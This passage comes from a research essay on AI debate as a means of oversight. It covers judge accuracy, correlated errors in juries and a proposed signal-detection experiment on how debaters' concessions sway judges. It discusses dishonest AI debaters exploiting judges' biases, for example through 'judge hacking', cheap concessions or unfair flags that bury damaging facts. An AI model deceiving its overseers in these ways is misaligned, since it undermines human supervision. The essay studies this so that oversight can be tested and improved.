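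An honest debater whose best evidence is subtle can fail to persuade a strict judge. Early in training, when neither debater argues well, a strict judge would leave nearly every debate at 50-50, giving the debaters almost no signal about what to improve. Strict judging probably works better for using trained debaters than for training them from scratch.

There is some direct evidence on how well people can follow it. Bowman described the experiment behind *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, in which people played both debaters and judge, and the judges had months of practice and discussion. Their accuracy rose to about 84%, but they confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Bowman's main worry was that people may have blind spots that no amount of training removes.

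Judges without that practice can also be selective by trusting only their most confident verdicts. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgments remained. Confident mistakes made up about 7% of all judgments, much the same as in Bowman's account, but there were far fewer confident correct answers than in that account. The overconfident judges in the detective debates also showed that confidence is a poor substitute for sufficient reason.

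*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends that a judge commit to its own answer before using the one it has to assess. The paper's evidence comes from settings closer to consultancy than to debate, and a judge who can't read the story has no answer to commit to. That judge could still list in advance what would settle the question, such as a fuel reading, an order from the mate or the captain's own explanation, but not the date of the storm. An honest debater may find decisive evidence the judge didn't foresee, so the judge would have to use the list as a guide and accept other evidence too.

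### Juries and shared mistakes

If one judge is too easily impressed by a concession, several judges might outvote the mistake. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) showed that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. It also warned that a jury will preserve a bias its members share.

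How much a jury helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Let $q$ be the chance that a juror gets a particular question right, which may vary from one question to the next. Three jurors who vote by majority are then right with probability

$$P(\text{majority right}) = 3\,E[q^2] - 2\,E[q^3]$$

where $E$ is the average over questions. If each juror is right 60% of the time on every question, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If some questions fool nearly everybody and others fool nearly nobody, the votes mostly repeat one another. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when jurors are always right or wrong together. With a correlation of 0.7 and their model of how $q$ varies, the same three jurors would be right only 60.3% of the time.

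Yang and colleagues measured correlations that high or higher when they sampled the same model several times on a benchmark designed to mislead judges. The correlations were 0.66 to 0.71 for one family of models and 0.94 to 0.97 for another. Juries of one, three and five copies of the smallest model scored 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. That model was wrong more often than right, so adding independent votes would have lowered its score, and the example shows only that the extra votes added little. Mixing models from different families didn't make the votes independent either.

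*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that marked answers as right or wrong. The best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single model, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also concludes that neither a larger judge nor a more varied panel makes supervision trustworthy again when checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one.

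These studies tested judges on finished answers, so they apply to debate by analogy. Carro and colleagues' panels read actual debates, and their results were slightly more favorable to diversity. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven varied AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered that of seven copies of one model from 50.9% to 48.1%. The varied judges also had different assigned personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. People gained from voting separately, but discussing the debate first did not help (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

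How well a jury handles a concession depends on how correlated its judges' responses to that admission are. If some judges give the storm correction too much credit and others read it as a sign of weakness, their errors could cancel out, but someone would first have to measure which judges make which mistake.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Such a test could use fictional worlds like those in the fact-checking experiment, because no judge could know the answers beforehand. For each question, researchers would write one debate and then produce versions that differ only in one debater's concession and the opponent's reply to it. The debater would concede nothing, a minor point, or a point that damages its case, with a neutral sentence of the same length replacing any missing concession. That debater would defend the correct answer in half the debates and the wrong one in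 the other half. After each concession, the opponent would either flag it as immaterial or say something neutral. This makes ten conditions, since the opponent can't flag a concession when the debater makes none.

In two more conditions, the judge would read the damaging fact in a list of agreed facts before the debate, and neither debater would present it as an admission. A model would then rewrite every speech in the same plain style, with instructions to keep admissions of error.

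Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure. Let $H$ be how often the judge sides with the altered debater when its answer is correct, and $F$ how often it does so when the answer is wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of cognitive science, separates two things that can change:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

Here $z$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. $d'$ measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and $c$ measures the judge's bias, which is towards the altered debater when $c$ is negative. *Can we trust the judge* proposes using techniques from cognitive science to test debate, and this technique fits the problem well.

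Suppose that without a concession $H$ is 65% and $F$ is 35%. If a trivial concession raises them to 74% and 45%, $d'$ stays at about 0.77 while $c$ falls from 0 to about −0.26. The judge trusts the debater more but is no better at telling when it is right. Average accuracy falls only from 65% to 64.5%, because the gain when the conceding debater is right nearly offsets the loss when it is wrong. But if only dishonest debaters used the tactic, accuracy in the debates where they used it would fall from 65% to 55%. If the concession instead moved $H$ to 70% and $F$ to 30%, $d'$ would rise to about 1.05, and the judge would have learned something useful, perhaps because the correction removed a distraction.

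| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A cheap concession raises $H$ and $F$ together | The judge gives unearned credit for candour |
| A cheap concession raises $F$ more than $H$ | The tactic helps dishonest debaters more, which is the worst case for debate |
| A costly concession hurts as much as the same fact in the agreed list | The judge treats the admission purely as evidence |
| A costly concession hurts less than the same fact in the agreed list | The judge gives credit for candour or takes the fact less seriously because of who admitted it |
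| A flag removes the gain from a cheap concession but leaves the effect of a costly one | Flagging works and doesn't hide real evidence |
| A flag makes the judge ignore a costly concession too | A debater can use unfair flags to bury damaging facts |

If a damaging concession hurts a debater less than the agreed fact does, researchers could investigate why by asking the judge how likely it thinks an unrelated, uncheckable claim by the same debater is. If the judge's estimate rises, the debater has gained credibility. If it doesn't, but the judge rates the damaging fact as less important, the better explanation is the one the mock trials favoured, that listeners reinterpret the fact. The researchers should ask after the verdict so that the question can't influence it.

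Detecting a difference of 8.6 points between two conditions, the average shift in the detective debates, would take about 520 judgments per condition, or over 6,000 across all twelve. AI judges would make this affordable, but the researchers would need hundreds of different questions, because repeated votes by one model on the same debate add little information. They could then recruit people for the few comparisons that looked most important.

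Because the researchers would insert concessions equally on both sides, a minor concession in this experiment would not indicate which answer is right, and judges would be wrong to give it any credit. In ordinary debates some credit might be justified, but researchers could only learn how much by counting concessions in debates where the debaters argue freely.
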